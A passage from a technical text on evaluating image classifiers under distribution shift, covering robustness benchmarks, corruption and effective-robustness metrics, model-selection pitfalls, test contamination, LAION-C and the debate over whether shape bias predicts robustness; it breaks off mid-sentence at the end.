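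A team without group labels can start by reweighting the classes and whitening the features before it fits the last layer. It should then label some images by group for validation, because choosing a model without those labels can lower accuracy by more than the choice of method raises it. Sorting the images by class first reduces the work. In data like Waterbirds, finding 50 waterbirds on land means checking about 4,300 random images, but only about 1,000 images of waterbirds. Even with 50 images, a measured accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. If the search finds no images that break the shortcut, the team has none to use for balancing or last-layer retraining and has to create some by changing the backgrounds.

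## Evaluating robustness under distribution shift

Worst-group accuracy only covers shortcuts that a team has already named and labelled. In use, a model may meet several changes at once, such as new cameras, new places and new kinds of picture. Researchers have built public test sets for many of these changes. A team can use them as follows:

1. Write down how the images in use will differ from the training images.
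2. Choose tests that contain those differences, and add its own test if no public one does.
3. Fix the rule for choosing the model, its settings and its stopping point before looking at any test result.
4. Report accuracy on ordinary, in-distribution images beside every result.

Suppose a team trains an animal classifier on photographs from automatic wildlife cameras and plans to use it in another park, where the backgrounds, lighting and camera angles will be different. The team should hold out whole camera sites for testing, because a random selection of photographs would include the same trees and paths as the training set. Testing on animal sketches would do little to predict how well the classifier will work in the new park.

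### What the common tests change

| Test | What changes | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | Software adds noise, blur, weather effects and other damage to ImageNet's validation images | Training may include similar damage |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures and other renditions replace photographs | It covers only some of the ImageNet classes |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches replace photographs | Colour, texture and background mostly disappear together |
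| ImageNet-A | Unedited photographs that fooled earlier networks | The selection depends on those networks' weaknesses |
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, collected in nearly the same way as ImageNet's | Most shortcuts probably still work |
| ObjectNet | Household objects appear in unusual poses and settings | Several causes of error change at once |
| WILDS | Ten data sets with real changes, such as a new hospital or region | Each data set has its own task and measure |
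| DomainBed | Seven data sets, each with a source or style of image held out of training | Results depend heavily on how the team chooses its model |

A test can expose a shortcut only if the cue's relation to the label changes. Cows probably stand on grass about as often in ImageNetV2 as in ImageNet, so ImageNetV2 is unlikely to expose a model that uses grass to recognize cows. Sketches remove several cues at once, so a low score on them isn't enough to determine which missing cue caused the errors.

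When a test covers fewer classes than ImageNet, ordinary accuracy should be measured on the same classes. For example, a model might score 80% on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, 90% on ordinary photographs of the 200 classes in a test, and 70% on the test. The shift then lowers its accuracy by 20 percentage points, although comparing 80% with 70% would suggest a drop of 10.

Robustness to one kind of shift is also weak evidence of robustness to another. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) cites earlier work in which robustness to synthetic changes, the kind used in *ImageNet-C*, did not guarantee robustness to natural ones. Conversely, Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) found in *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* that a large CLIP model kept 93.8% of its ImageNet accuracy under natural shifts such as sketches and unusual views, but only 67.6%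 under synthetic ones such as blur, noise and stylisation.

### Mean corruption error

Some kinds of damage make images much harder to recognise than others. *Mean corruption error*, the usual summary of ImageNet-C, allows for this by dividing a model's errors by those of AlexNet. Write *E*(*c*, *s*) for the model's error rate under corruption *c* at strength *s*, and *A*(*c*, *s*) for AlexNet's. Then

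CE(c) = 100 × Σₛ E(c, s) / Σₛ A(c, s),

where the sums cover five strengths. The mean corruption error is the average of CE(*c*) over the 15 kinds of corruption. A score of 100 matches AlexNet, and lower is better. The average corruption errors in the earlier tables on stylised training use this scale, so a standard ResNet-50's score of about 75 does not mean that it misclassified 75% of the images.

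Suppose a model's error rates under five strengths of blur are 40%, 45%, 50%, 60% and 70%, and AlexNet's are 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%. The sums are 265 and 395, so the model's corruption error for blur is 265/395, or 67%. Its plain average error is 53%.

Part of that advantage may come from the model's higher accuracy on clean images. If the model gets 24% of clean images wrong and AlexNet gets 44% wrong, blur adds an average of 29 points to the model's error and 35 to AlexNet's. The ratio of these increases, called the *relative* corruption error, is 29/35, or 83%. The model is much more accurate than AlexNet on blurred images, but blur raises its error only slightly less. A paper that reports only the unadjusted corruption error can present a general gain in accuracy as a gain in robustness.

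### Effective robustness

*Effective robustness* also tries to separate these two kinds of gain. Taori and colleagues introduced it in 2020, after testing a large collection of ImageNet models on natural shifts. The researcher fits a line to the results of standard models and uses it to predict shifted accuracy from ordinary accuracy:

effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(ordinary accuracy),

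where *β* is the fitted prediction. Take an illustrative model with an ordinary accuracy of 80%. If the line predicts 60% on the shifted images and the model scores 66%, its effective robustness is 6 points.

The relation is usually closer to a straight line after a *probit* transformation, which converts each accuracy to a position on the normal curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. If Φ⁻¹ is this transformation, the fitted line is

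Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + b.

In the example, 80% becomes 0.84 and 60% becomes 0.25. If the slope *a* is 1, then *b* is −0.59, and the same line gives predictions for other models:

| Illustrative model | Ordinary accuracy | Predicted | Shifted accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 80% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| First remedy | 80% | 60% | 66% | 6 |
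| Second remedy | 75% | 53% | 60% | 7 |
| Larger network | 90% | 76% | 74% | −2 |

The second remedy has the highest effective robustness, although it only lowered ordinary accuracy. The larger network classifies the most shifted images correctly but has the lowest effective robustness. For someone choosing a model to deploy, accuracy on shifted images is the first measure to check. Effective robustness is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a training method had any effect beyond improving the network in general.

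The measure also depends on the reference models. ImageNet photographs are in-distribution for a network trained on ImageNet, but not necessarily for a CLIP model trained on web images. A CLIP model may lie above the line partly because the horizontal axis doesn't measure its in-distribution accuracy. Sampling error also gives the first remedy's 66% on 1,000 shifted images a margin of about three points, before allowing for any uncertainty in the line.

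Other definitions of robustness have similar problems. Feuer and colleagues call a model robust if it scores at least 75% on ImageNet and keeps at least 90% of that accuracy under shift. Under natural shifts, their large CLIP model passes and EfficientNet-L2, a large CNN, fails:

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Share kept under natural shifts | Share kept under artificial shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
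| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.5% | 93.8% | 67.6% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 88.3% | 80.7% | 81.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3% | 42.3% | 47.1% |

Multiplying the first two columns gives a shifted accuracy of about 71% for both large models. The "robust" model lost less accuracy but started lower. EfficientNet-L2 would be the better choice for damaged images.

### Accuracy on the line

In 2021, Miller and colleagues gave the pattern behind these fitted lines its usual name, *accuracy on the line*. Across many models and tests, higher accuracy on the ordinary test went with higher accuracy on the shifted one, and the relationship was often almost exactly linear after the probit transformation. One explanation, from Mania and Sra, is that the ordinary and shifted tests contain broadly similar images and that a weaker model rarely gets an image right when a stronger one gets it wrong.

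If this pattern held everywhere, a team could mostly ignore shortcuts and work on ordinary accuracy. But a line across a wide range of models can hide the comparison that matters. Suppose that three models follow the background on some images and the animal on the rest, and that the background is right 95% of the time on ordinary images but only 50% of the time after the shift:

| Illustrative model | Images decided by background | Accuracy when it uses the animal | Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
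|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 70% | 75% | 66% |
| B | 50% | 90% | 92.5% | 70% |
| C | 20% | 90% | 91% | 82% |

Models A and B fit the usual pattern, because B recognises animals much better. The pattern reverses between B and C. A team that chose by ordinary accuracy would pick B, which scores 12 points lower than C in use.

#### When the line slopes down

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found such reversals in real data in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. Their main example is Camelyon17, a dataset of microscope images of tissue from several hospitals. They took ten DenseNet networks that differed only in their random seed and retrained only the last layer of each for one to ten epochs with ten further seeds, which gave 1,000 models. For nearly every starting network, the models with higher accuracy on the hospitals used in training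 did worse on the new one.

The models differed little in ordinary accuracy, so the researchers also used diversity training to produce a wider range of last layers. As ordinary accuracy increased across these models, accuracy at the new hospital first rose and then fell. A team selecting models by ordinary accuracy would therefore reject some of the best ones for the new hospital.

Teney and colleagues could also make the reversal disappear by keeping only the models trained for ten epochs and plotting all ten starting networks together. The models then formed a vertical line because they had almost the same ordinary accuracy but very different shifted accuracy, as in an earlier study by Wenzel and colleagues. Pooling the starting networks hid the falling trend within each one.

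Four of five further data sets also showed, to some extent, an inverse relationship between accuracy on ordinary and shifted data. On Waterbirds, the training epoch with the best accuracy on ordinary data was often not the best on shifted data, so ordinary validation is a poor guide for deciding when to stop training, as well as for choosing a method.

Plotting many models in this way can help a team diagnose its problem. The following readings come from Teney and colleagues' account:

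| Pattern across models | Likely reason | What it means for the team |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | The shift is mild | Better ordinary accuracy should help |
| Vertical line | Several rules fit the training data equally well | The team needs further data or a suitable inductive bias |
| Flat line at low accuracy | The shift is too severe for the models to transfer | The task needs much stronger constraints |
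| Falling line | A cue that helps on ordinary images misleads after the shift | Some ordinary accuracy may have to go |
| No clear trend | Several rules fit, and training often stops at a poor one | Ordinary accuracy is of little use for choosing |

#### Benchmarks without a harmful shortcut

Models with higher accuracy on the original distribution often also have higher accuracy under shift, but this pattern, called accuracy on the line, may reflect the test more than the models. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on a shortcut, and show that the pattern disappears when those conditions hold. They found the pattern in most of the leading benchmarks they audited. They conclude that these benchmarks are *misspecified* for testing shortcuts,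 because using a shortcut doesn't hurt a model's accuracy under the shift.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model that detects collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the positive training images show a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. X-rays from another hospital would not expose the model's reliance on the tubes if most of that hospital's patients with collapsed lungs also had them. The test needs X-rays of untreated patients with collapsed lungs. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest looking for events, such as a pandemic, that naturally change these associations.

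This argument applies only to shortcuts. A benchmark with a rising line can still be a good test of robustness to blur or a new camera, if the team expects that change.

A line over a whole test set can also conceal harmful shortcuts in part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a search method called OODSelect to find those parts:

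1. Train hundreds or thousands of models and measure their ordinary accuracy.
2. Record which of the shifted images each model classifies correctly.
3. Give every shifted image a weight between 0 and 1, and adjust the weights until the selected images have the lowest possible correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy.
4. Check the selected images on models that played no part in the search.

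The table gives the largest subsets they report with a correlation below −0.3:

| Data set | Shift | Shifted images | Subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | New hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Camelyon, one test hospital | New hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | New photograph collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Terra Incognita | New wildlife camera site | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
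| PACS | Sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

Ordinary and shifted accuracy had a correlation of 0.89 on the full Terra Incognita test, but −0.77 on 1,000 selected images. The selected images included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while those left out tended to show animals in the centre of the frame in daylight. The correlation stayed positive on randomly chosen subsets and was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so difficult or mislabelled images alone do not explain the reversal.

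It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes one of the researchers, Marzyeh Ghassemi, as saying that the model that is best on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data. The correlations are weaker than that suggests. A correlation of −0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation between models, so many models with high ordinary accuracy could still do well on the subset. The selected X-rays are also hard to describe as a separate group. A label for other pleural conditions applied to 68% of them, compared with 61% of the full set.

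The models also differed in architecture and pre-training, so a subset that happens to suit one family of networks could produce a negative correlation without any shortcut. OODSelect is probably best used to find images for a person to inspect. It needs labelled images from the new setting and a large pool of models, so it cannot replace a test chosen in advance.

### Choosing the model and the baseline

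*Domain generalisation* means training a model to work on a new source of images, and each source or style is a *domain*. The PACS dataset, for example, has seven kinds of object in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Researchers train a model on three of these domains and test it on the fourth.

By 2020, researchers had proposed many methods for domain generalisation, but they had tested them with different networks, data splits and rules for choosing a model. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed to compare these methods under the same conditions, initially with nine methods and seven data sets. *Empirical risk minimisation*, which minimises the average training loss over all the domains, matched the best published results when carefully implemented and tuned.

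They also argued that a method without a rule for model selection is incomplete. DomainBed has three such rules:

- **Training-domain validation.** The team holds back some images from each training domain and picks the model with the highest accuracy on them. This is cheap, but the held-back images contain the same shortcuts as the rest.
- **Leaving one domain out.** The team leaves out each training domain in turn, finds the settings that work best on the domains left out, and then retrains on all of them. This is closer to the real task, but it takes more computation and relies on the new domain differing in a similar way.
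- **Test-domain validation.** The team chooses by accuracy on images from the test domain. This can show what a method is capable of, but the result is not a fair estimate for a domain that nobody has seen.

Choosing a method's settings by their test results can make it look better than an equally accurate baseline. Suppose 20 settings of a new method are equally good, but their measured accuracy varies by chance with a standard deviation of two points. The best of the 20 will score about 3.7 points above the true value on average. If the baseline had only one run, the new method would appear to beat it by about that much. Giving both methods 20 settings would remove the advantage, but both scores would still be too high.

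A team with labelled images from two new sources, such as two camera sites absent from training, can avoid the problem by choosing its model on one and reporting results on the other. The source used to choose the model should include the expected shift.

*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) says DomainBed showed that most earlier gains came from inconsistent evaluation, not better algorithms. It puts the number of methods in DomainBed at 14, while the original DomainBed abstract gives nine. It also introduces a benchmark for models that combine several kinds of input, which compares nine methods using the same network backbones, data splits and selection rules. Inconsistent evaluation evidently persisted after DomainBed, the first benchmark to address it.

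#### What the success of plain training means

DomainBed is strong evidence against claims of general robustness, but weaker evidence about whether a method works against a particular known shortcut. If most of its data sets contain no harmful shortcut, a method that removes shortcuts has little to gain on them and may discard useful cues, so plain training should perform better.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proposes a related explanation for the better results on Waterbirds and CelebA: the shortcut in these datasets is simple and its relation to the label changes strongly between groups, so a method given the group labels can isolate it. The shifts in DomainBed tend to be subtle and spread over many features. The explanation broadly fits the results, but it is a theoretical interpretation of earlier benchmarks rather than a controlled comparison between them.

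The same paper includes an experiment on ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colours become misleading after the shift. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains a model to learn features that support the same classifier in every training domain. The reference network receives only grey digits, so it cannot use colour.

| Training images | Plain training | IRM | Grey digits |
|---|---|---|---|
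| 500 | 69.0% | 72.0% | 82.0% |
| 2,000 | 90.0% | 91.0% | 93.0% |

With 500 images, IRM scored three points higher than plain training. With 2,000 images, plain training improved by 21 points and IRM's lead shrank to one point. When a new method also gets more data or a better starting network, researchers can therefore easily credit the method with gains that came from those advantages.

### Tests that are no longer new

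Clean ImageNet photographs contain little of the damage in ImageNet-C, so a network trained only on them has to handle unfamiliar changes to score well. Billions of web images include blurred, noisy and heavily compressed photographs, as well as paintings and sketches, so a high score doesn't show that a network trained on them can handle an unfamiliar change.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) tested how much this exposure matters. It divided LAION images into clean sets of natural photographs and of renditions, and trained CLIP models on different mixtures of them. Models trained on only one domain generalised about as poorly as ImageNet-trained models. Dataset size alone therefore doesn't explain CLIP's robustness, much of which seems to come from training on the relevant kinds of image.

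A team whose users will upload sketches needs a model that has already learned from sketches. That earlier exposure is a problem when someone uses a sketch benchmark to argue that the model will cope with changes absent from its training data.

*Test-set leakage* is a separate problem that occurs when the training data includes the test's own images or answers. In *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained open vision-language models on popular benchmarks to test whether existing methods could detect the contamination. The methods either failed or gave inconsistent results. The researchers instead made controlled changes to the meaning of test items, and the contaminated models did not generalise to the changed items. A team without access to the training data can use a similar idea by writing and photographing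 its own test items, which is slow but avoids images that have been online for years.

#### LAION-C

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, tried to restore a test of unfamiliar damage by designing six artificial distortions that should be rare even on the web:

- **Mosaic:** replace each tile of the image with another picture of similar average colour.
- **Glitched:** shift parts of the image sideways and move its colour channels apart.
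- **Vertical lines:** redraw the image as short, bent line segments.
- **Geometric shapes:** cover it with up to 1,000 circles, stars and other figures.
- **Stickers:** cover it with up to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.
- **Luminance checkerboard:** make alternate squares of a grid much lighter or darker.

Each distortion has five strengths, from nearly harmless to so severe that either people or a medium-sized vision transformer perform at chance. The test has 16 classes with 273 photographs each, or about 131,000 distorted images in all. The researchers tested 58 vision models, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 19 people. A selection of the results, averaged over the five strengths, is:

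| Observer | ImageNet | LAION-C | Mosaic | Glitched | Lines | Checkerboard | Shapes | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 89.8% | 67.5% | 48.8% | 70.8% | 53.6% | 97.2% | 81.0% | 53.4% |
| EVA02-L | 90.1% | 66.8% | 53.6% | 78.2% | 58.2% | 93.6% | 76.4% | 40.6% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-21K | 85.5% | 47.1% | 46.4% | 62.0% | 42.8% | 71.4% | 42.4% | 17.6% |
| ViT-B/32, CLIP on LAION | 85.4% | 36.4% | 36.8% | 35.8% | 35.2% | 54.0% | 37.6% | 19.2% |
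| ResNet-50 | 81.2% | 19.9% | 28.0% | 20.8% | 18.8% | 23.4% | 21.2% | 7.0% |
| GPT-4o | – | 54.1% | 42.8% | 65.1% | 45.4% | 80.1% | 54.2% | 36.5% |
| Best human | – | 55.2% | 58.0% | 78.7% | 55.3% | 63.4% | 40.4% | 35.7% |
| Average human | – | 47.0% | 50.8% | 71.0% | 43.6% | 53.1% | 34.3% | 29.1% |

The two ViT-B models differ by 0.1 points on ImageNet and by almost 11 on LAION-C, so LAION-C can separate models that score almost the same on ImageNet. Li and colleagues also report a standard deviation of about 27% on LAION-C, compared with an average of about 10% on older tests. That comparison uses nine models pre-trained on LAION-2B, not all 58. It also covers every strength of distortion, so some of the larger spread may come from that wide range.

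The best models matched or beat the best people on most distortions, although people did slightly better on mosaics. The comparison somewhat favours the models because each person saw only two of the six distortions, so the "best human" is the best of about six people, while the best model is the best of 58. However, people had 2.5 seconds to look at each image, much longer than in many earlier experiments.

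The models' lead may also come from shortcuts. At the highest strength, the stickers cover about 92% of the object. Li and colleagues suspect that some models classify these images from what remains of the background, so a higher score on stickers could mean more reliance on the background. People and models also tended to fail on different images. The models' accuracy on LAION-C cannot show that they recognise objects by the intended features.

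The evidence that LAION-C's distortions are new to web-trained models is indirect. The LAION-C paper reports that images resembling ImageNet-C were easy to find in LAION, that models do worse on LAION-C, and that LAION-C images lie further from LAION's in a CLIP model's features (a distance of about 70, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C). But an image can be hard because the distortion has destroyed the information in it, and a greater average distance does not prove that LAION contains no similar images. Photo mosaics and digital glitch effects, for example, existed well before this test.

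To check that the distorted images still contained enough information, the researchers fine-tuned a large transformer on more than 336,000 images with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines. The test is therefore mostly solvable, but these distortions are no longer unfamiliar to a model that has trained on them. The figures for stickers need more care because the paper's summary gives a starting accuracy of 24.6%, while the values in its breakdown by strength average about 45%.

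LAION-C and ImageNet-C rank models differently. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.66, so about one pair in six changes order between the tests. Neither ranking may hold for images from wildlife cameras or hospital scanners, which don't have stars overlaid on them. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro also perform much worse than current models.

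### What a robustness report must state

| Item | Minimum information |
|---|---|
| Expected shift | How images in use will differ from the training images, and which cues will change their relation to the label |
| Training data | Pre-training collections, augmentation, and any known overlap with the test images or their style |
| Model selection | The rule, the images used for it, and when the team fixed it |
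| Baseline | Plain training with the same starting network, data, augmentation and number of settings tried |
| Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy on in-distribution images of the same classes as the shifted test |
| Shifted accuracy | A separate result for each test, domain or corruption, with the number of images |
| Mean corruption error | Errors on clean images and the source of the AlexNet figures |
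| Effective robustness | The reference models, the fitted line and the predicted accuracy |
| Variation | The number of training runs and the spread between them |
| Subsets | The worst group or domain, and whether the ranking of models reverses in any part of the test |
| Comparison with people | The number of people per condition, the viewing time and the choice of answers |

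## Whether reliance on shape predicts robustness

The paper in which Geirhos and colleagues introduced the cue-conflict images appeared at a conference in 2019, and its full title ends with the claim that "increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness". This can mean three different things:

- Among existing models, those with higher shape-bias scores tend to be more robust.
- Making a network rely more on shape causes it to become more robust.
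- A team can use the shape-bias score to choose between models.

Any of these could be true without the others. For example, if larger training sets raised both the score and robustness, models with higher scores would tend to be more robust, but raising the score in some other way might not improve robustness.

The 2019 results are mixed. The network that scored 81% on shape bias was less accurate than the standard one and, on average, no more resistant to damaged images. The most accurate network finished its training on ordinary images, and Kim and colleagues measured its shape bias at 23%, against 22% for the standard network. It did recognise isolated shapes better than the standard network, with a sensitivity of 0.68 against 0.56, so shape may still have helped.

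### Correlation across models

Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, tested 43 image classifiers, including CNNs, transformers and vision-language models. They measured how much accuracy remained after contrast changes, added noise and three kinds of filtering or scrambling. Models with higher shape-bias scores tended to be more robust by this measure, with a rank correlation of 0.79.

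The researchers also proposed a measure that predicts robustness better. It uses two altered copies of each test image:

- **Without texture:** a smoothing process called edge-enhancing diffusion spreads colour along edges but hardly at all across them. Surfaces lose their detail and outlines stay.
- **Without shape:** the program picks 32 random points, divides the image into cells around them, and fills each cell with a random piece of the same image.

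If *S* is accuracy without texture, *T* accuracy without shape and *O* accuracy on the original images, then

cue-decomposition robustness = (S + T) / (2O).

VGG-19, for example, scored 22.8% without texture, 77.4% without shape and 98.3% on the originals, which gives 51%. Across the 43 classifiers, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.95 with robustness. A few of them show where the shape-bias score goes wrong:

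| Model | Shape-bias score | Cue-decomposition robustness | Accuracy under corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 18% | 59% | 66.5% |
| FLAVA | 53% | 71% | 66.6% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 56% | 80% | 69.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 35% | 91% | 78.4% |
| EVA02-L | 54% | 96% | 80.3% |

FLAVA, a vision-language model, has almost three times ResNet-101's shape-bias score and the same robustness.

A model scores high on the new measure if it can classify images with either shape or texture removed, whereas the shape-bias score measures its preference for shape over texture. When Heinert and colleagues instead used the ratio of the same two accuracies, shape to texture, the correlation with robustness fell to 0.71. Accuracy on smoothed and shuffled images is already a kind of robustness, so its correlation with accuracy on filtered and noisy images is not very surprising. The researchers also chose their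 method of removing shape after comparing several on these same classifiers, which may have somewhat inflated the 0.95 correlation.

The result reversed for 23 segmentation networks, which label every pixel of a scene. On street scenes, with the images cut into 32 cells as before, the ratio of shape to texture had a rank correlation of 0.67 with robustness, while the new measure had only 0.47. Accuracy on the smoothed images alone correlated more strongly than either, at 0.76. A segmentation network's performance without texture therefore seems to predict robustness better than its performance without shape.

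These are all correlations between trained models that also differ in size, architecture and training data, so they cannot show how changing only a network's reliance on shape would affect its robustness.

### Separating shape from style

Stylised training makes a network rely more on shape, but it also exposes it to much more varied images. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tried to separate these two factors in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, using a small network, ResNet-18, and 20 ImageNet classes.

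The researchers mainly used edge maps, white-on-black drawings of an object's contours, which encourage a network to use shape without adding any variety of style. They could then apply painting styles to the edge maps, or blend the stylised edge maps half and half with the original photographs. One network trained only on photographs. Each of the others trained first on its own kind of image, then on a mixture that included photographs. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on ordinary images.

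The table shows counts of the models' answers on 100 cue-conflict images. The score is calculated from these counts, and the last column is an average over the 15 types of image corruption in ImageNet-C.

| Training images, besides photographs | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape-bias score | Accuracy on damaged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
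| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles in training images produces robustness and that the increase in shape bias is mostly a by-product. In their experiments, training on edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers but lowered accuracy on damaged images by 2.7 points. Adding painting styles to the edge maps raised that accuracy by 9.8 points. Blending in the photographs raised it by another 7.2 points, although shape answers dropped from 55 to 22. Styles from other photographs worked nearly as well as styles from paintings.

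They judge shape bias by the number of shape answers and by how much shuffling an image hurts the network's performance, so they rank the edge-map network above the one trained on stylised photographs. The usual score, which is the share of shape answers among all shape and texture answers, reverses that order because the stylised network almost never answered by texture. Their conclusion still holds under the usual score, but the support for it is weaker. Across the six networks, accuracy on damaged images has a correlation of about zero with the number of shape answers and about 0.4 with the usual score. With only six networks, 0.4 could easily be chance.

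The training was not fully matched either. In the second stage, the edge maps had a hundredth of the weight of the photographs, because a higher weight lowered ordinary accuracy, while stylised photographs had full weight. This difference could explain part of the gap between those two networks. The comparison between plain and stylised edge maps is the best evidence that style matters, and it is unaffected because both had the same low weight. The researchers report that their findings extend to 200 classes and to larger networks, including ResNet-50.

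A plausible reason edge maps did not help is that noise adds false edges to an image and blur weakens the real ones, so a network that depends on fine contours has no special protection against either.

In a further experiment, the researchers took the network trained only on photographs and froze all its filters. They then let training on damaged images adjust only the normalisation layers' scales and offsets, two numbers for each filter map. Accuracy on blurred images rose from 43.0% to 77.3%, and on images with speckle noise from 61.3% to 82.7%. Doing the same with stylised images doubled the number of shape answers, from 63 to 130 out of 400. The network had apparently learned filters that were useful for both purposes but gave them little weight. (This is not a fair way to prepare for ImageNet-C, because the network trains on the same kinds of damage as the test.)

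These experiments are evidence against a general causal link between shape and resistance to damaged images. Adversarial training is further evidence against it, because its strong form raises the shape-bias score but makes networks worse on most altered images. These results have little bearing on other shifts. Training on conflict images labelled by shape, for example, did improve ResNet-50's accuracy on sketches.

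### Choosing a model by its score

A fair test of whether the shape-bias score predicts robustness would compare models with the same architecture that differ only in training. Gavrikov and Keuper made this comparison with ResNet-50s in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024). According to a summary by Burgert and colleagues, neither shape bias nor texture bias reliably predicted how well the networks generalised.

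Other studies had concluded that more shape-biased models perform better. Kim and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to what each study held fixed. When they compared ResNet-50s with different training, a stronger preference for texture went with higher ImageNet accuracy. When they kept the training fixed and varied the architecture, a stronger preference for shape did. Five of their networks illustrate both patterns:

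| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Shape-bias score | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, stylised and ordinary images | 74.6% | 37% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 76.1% | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-50, 600 epochs on mixed and partly erased images | 80.3% | 19% | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| VGG-11, standard training | 70.4% | 11% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| ResNet-152, standard training | 78.3% | 29% | 0.64 | 0.52 |

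Among the three ResNet-50s, accuracy rises as the score falls. Among the networks with standard training, accuracy and the score rise together from VGG-11 to ResNet-50 to ResNet-152. A team therefore can't rely on the highest score to identify the most accurate network.

The sensitivities, which measure how well a network recognises each cue alone, explain much of this. The 600-epoch recipe made ResNet-50 better at both cues, which cannot be seen from a ratio. Across the ResNet-50s, higher sensitivity to shape and higher sensitivity to texture were each associated with higher accuracy. Kim and colleagues found the same within two families of large pre-trained models, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, though they tested only a few versions of each.

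Among CNNs with different architectures, however, the more accurate networks tended to be better at shape and worse at texture. The researchers suggest that this is due to the size of the receptive field, which had a rank correlation of 0.94 with shape sensitivity. Networks with smaller fields tended to be more sensitive to texture. This explanation is plausible but not established, because larger fields usually come with deeper networks.

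These results are all for in-distribution accuracy, measured on ImageNet's own validation images, and shortcuts can raise that accuracy too. Kim and colleagues did not test whether sensitivity to both cues predicts accuracy under a distribution shift, so their measure is not yet a sound basis for choosing robust models.

### Misleading textures in real photographs

Even if relying more on shape does not guarantee robustness, texture could still cause particular failures. In *Err on the Side of Texture*, Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024) looked for such failures in ImageNet-A, a collection of unedited photographs that fooled earlier networks, also called *natural adversarial examples*. They had noticed that photographs of very different objects misclassified as "honeycomb" often contained a similar honeycomb-like pattern.

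They first tested ResNet-50 on 362,880 generated images of pure texture in 56 categories, such as striped, woven and fluffy. The network classified more than 25,000 of these, about 7%, as an object with over 96% confidence. From its predictions they built a table of how strongly it associates each texture with each class. It associated braided textures with knots, for example, and waffled ones with waffle irons.

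They assigned each real photograph the texture whose row in the table was most similar to the network's output probabilities for that photograph. Over 90% of the ImageNet-A photographs had a texture other than the usual one for their true class. In up to 60% of the photographs, depending on the network, the texture was the usual one for the class the network wrongly predicted but not for the true class.

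Hoak and colleagues conclude that misleading textures explain natural adversarial examples. Their method makes this conclusion hard to support because it infers an image's texture from the network's own output. If a network classifies a photograph of a bee as "honeycomb" with 90% probability, its output resembles its output for honeycombed textures, so the method will probably report a honeycombed texture even if the picture has none. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that networks misclassify, so the method is bound to find some mismatch between the inferred texture and the true class.

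A check with ten graduate students partly supports the method. Given four textures to choose from for each photograph, they picked the same one as the method 61% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. But the photographs came from ordinary ImageNet, not ImageNet-A. A stronger test would be to have people name the textures in ImageNet-A photographs without seeing the predictions, or to edit a suspect texture and record whether the prediction changes.

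The study does show that texture alone can produce a very confident answer, and that some of the associations are undesirable. The network linked paisley patterns with aprons, although an apron needs no pattern. It also linked waffles with a waffled surface, but Hoak and colleagues point out that this surface is the main difference between a waffle and a pancake, so a network that ignored it would be worse.

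### When shape is not the intended feature

Outside everyday photographs, whole tasks may resemble the waffle more than the apron. Burgert and colleagues repeated their suppression test on five data sets of everyday photographs, five of medical images and five of satellite or aerial images, with a ResNet-50 for each. Because the data sets differ in difficulty, they rescaled the results:

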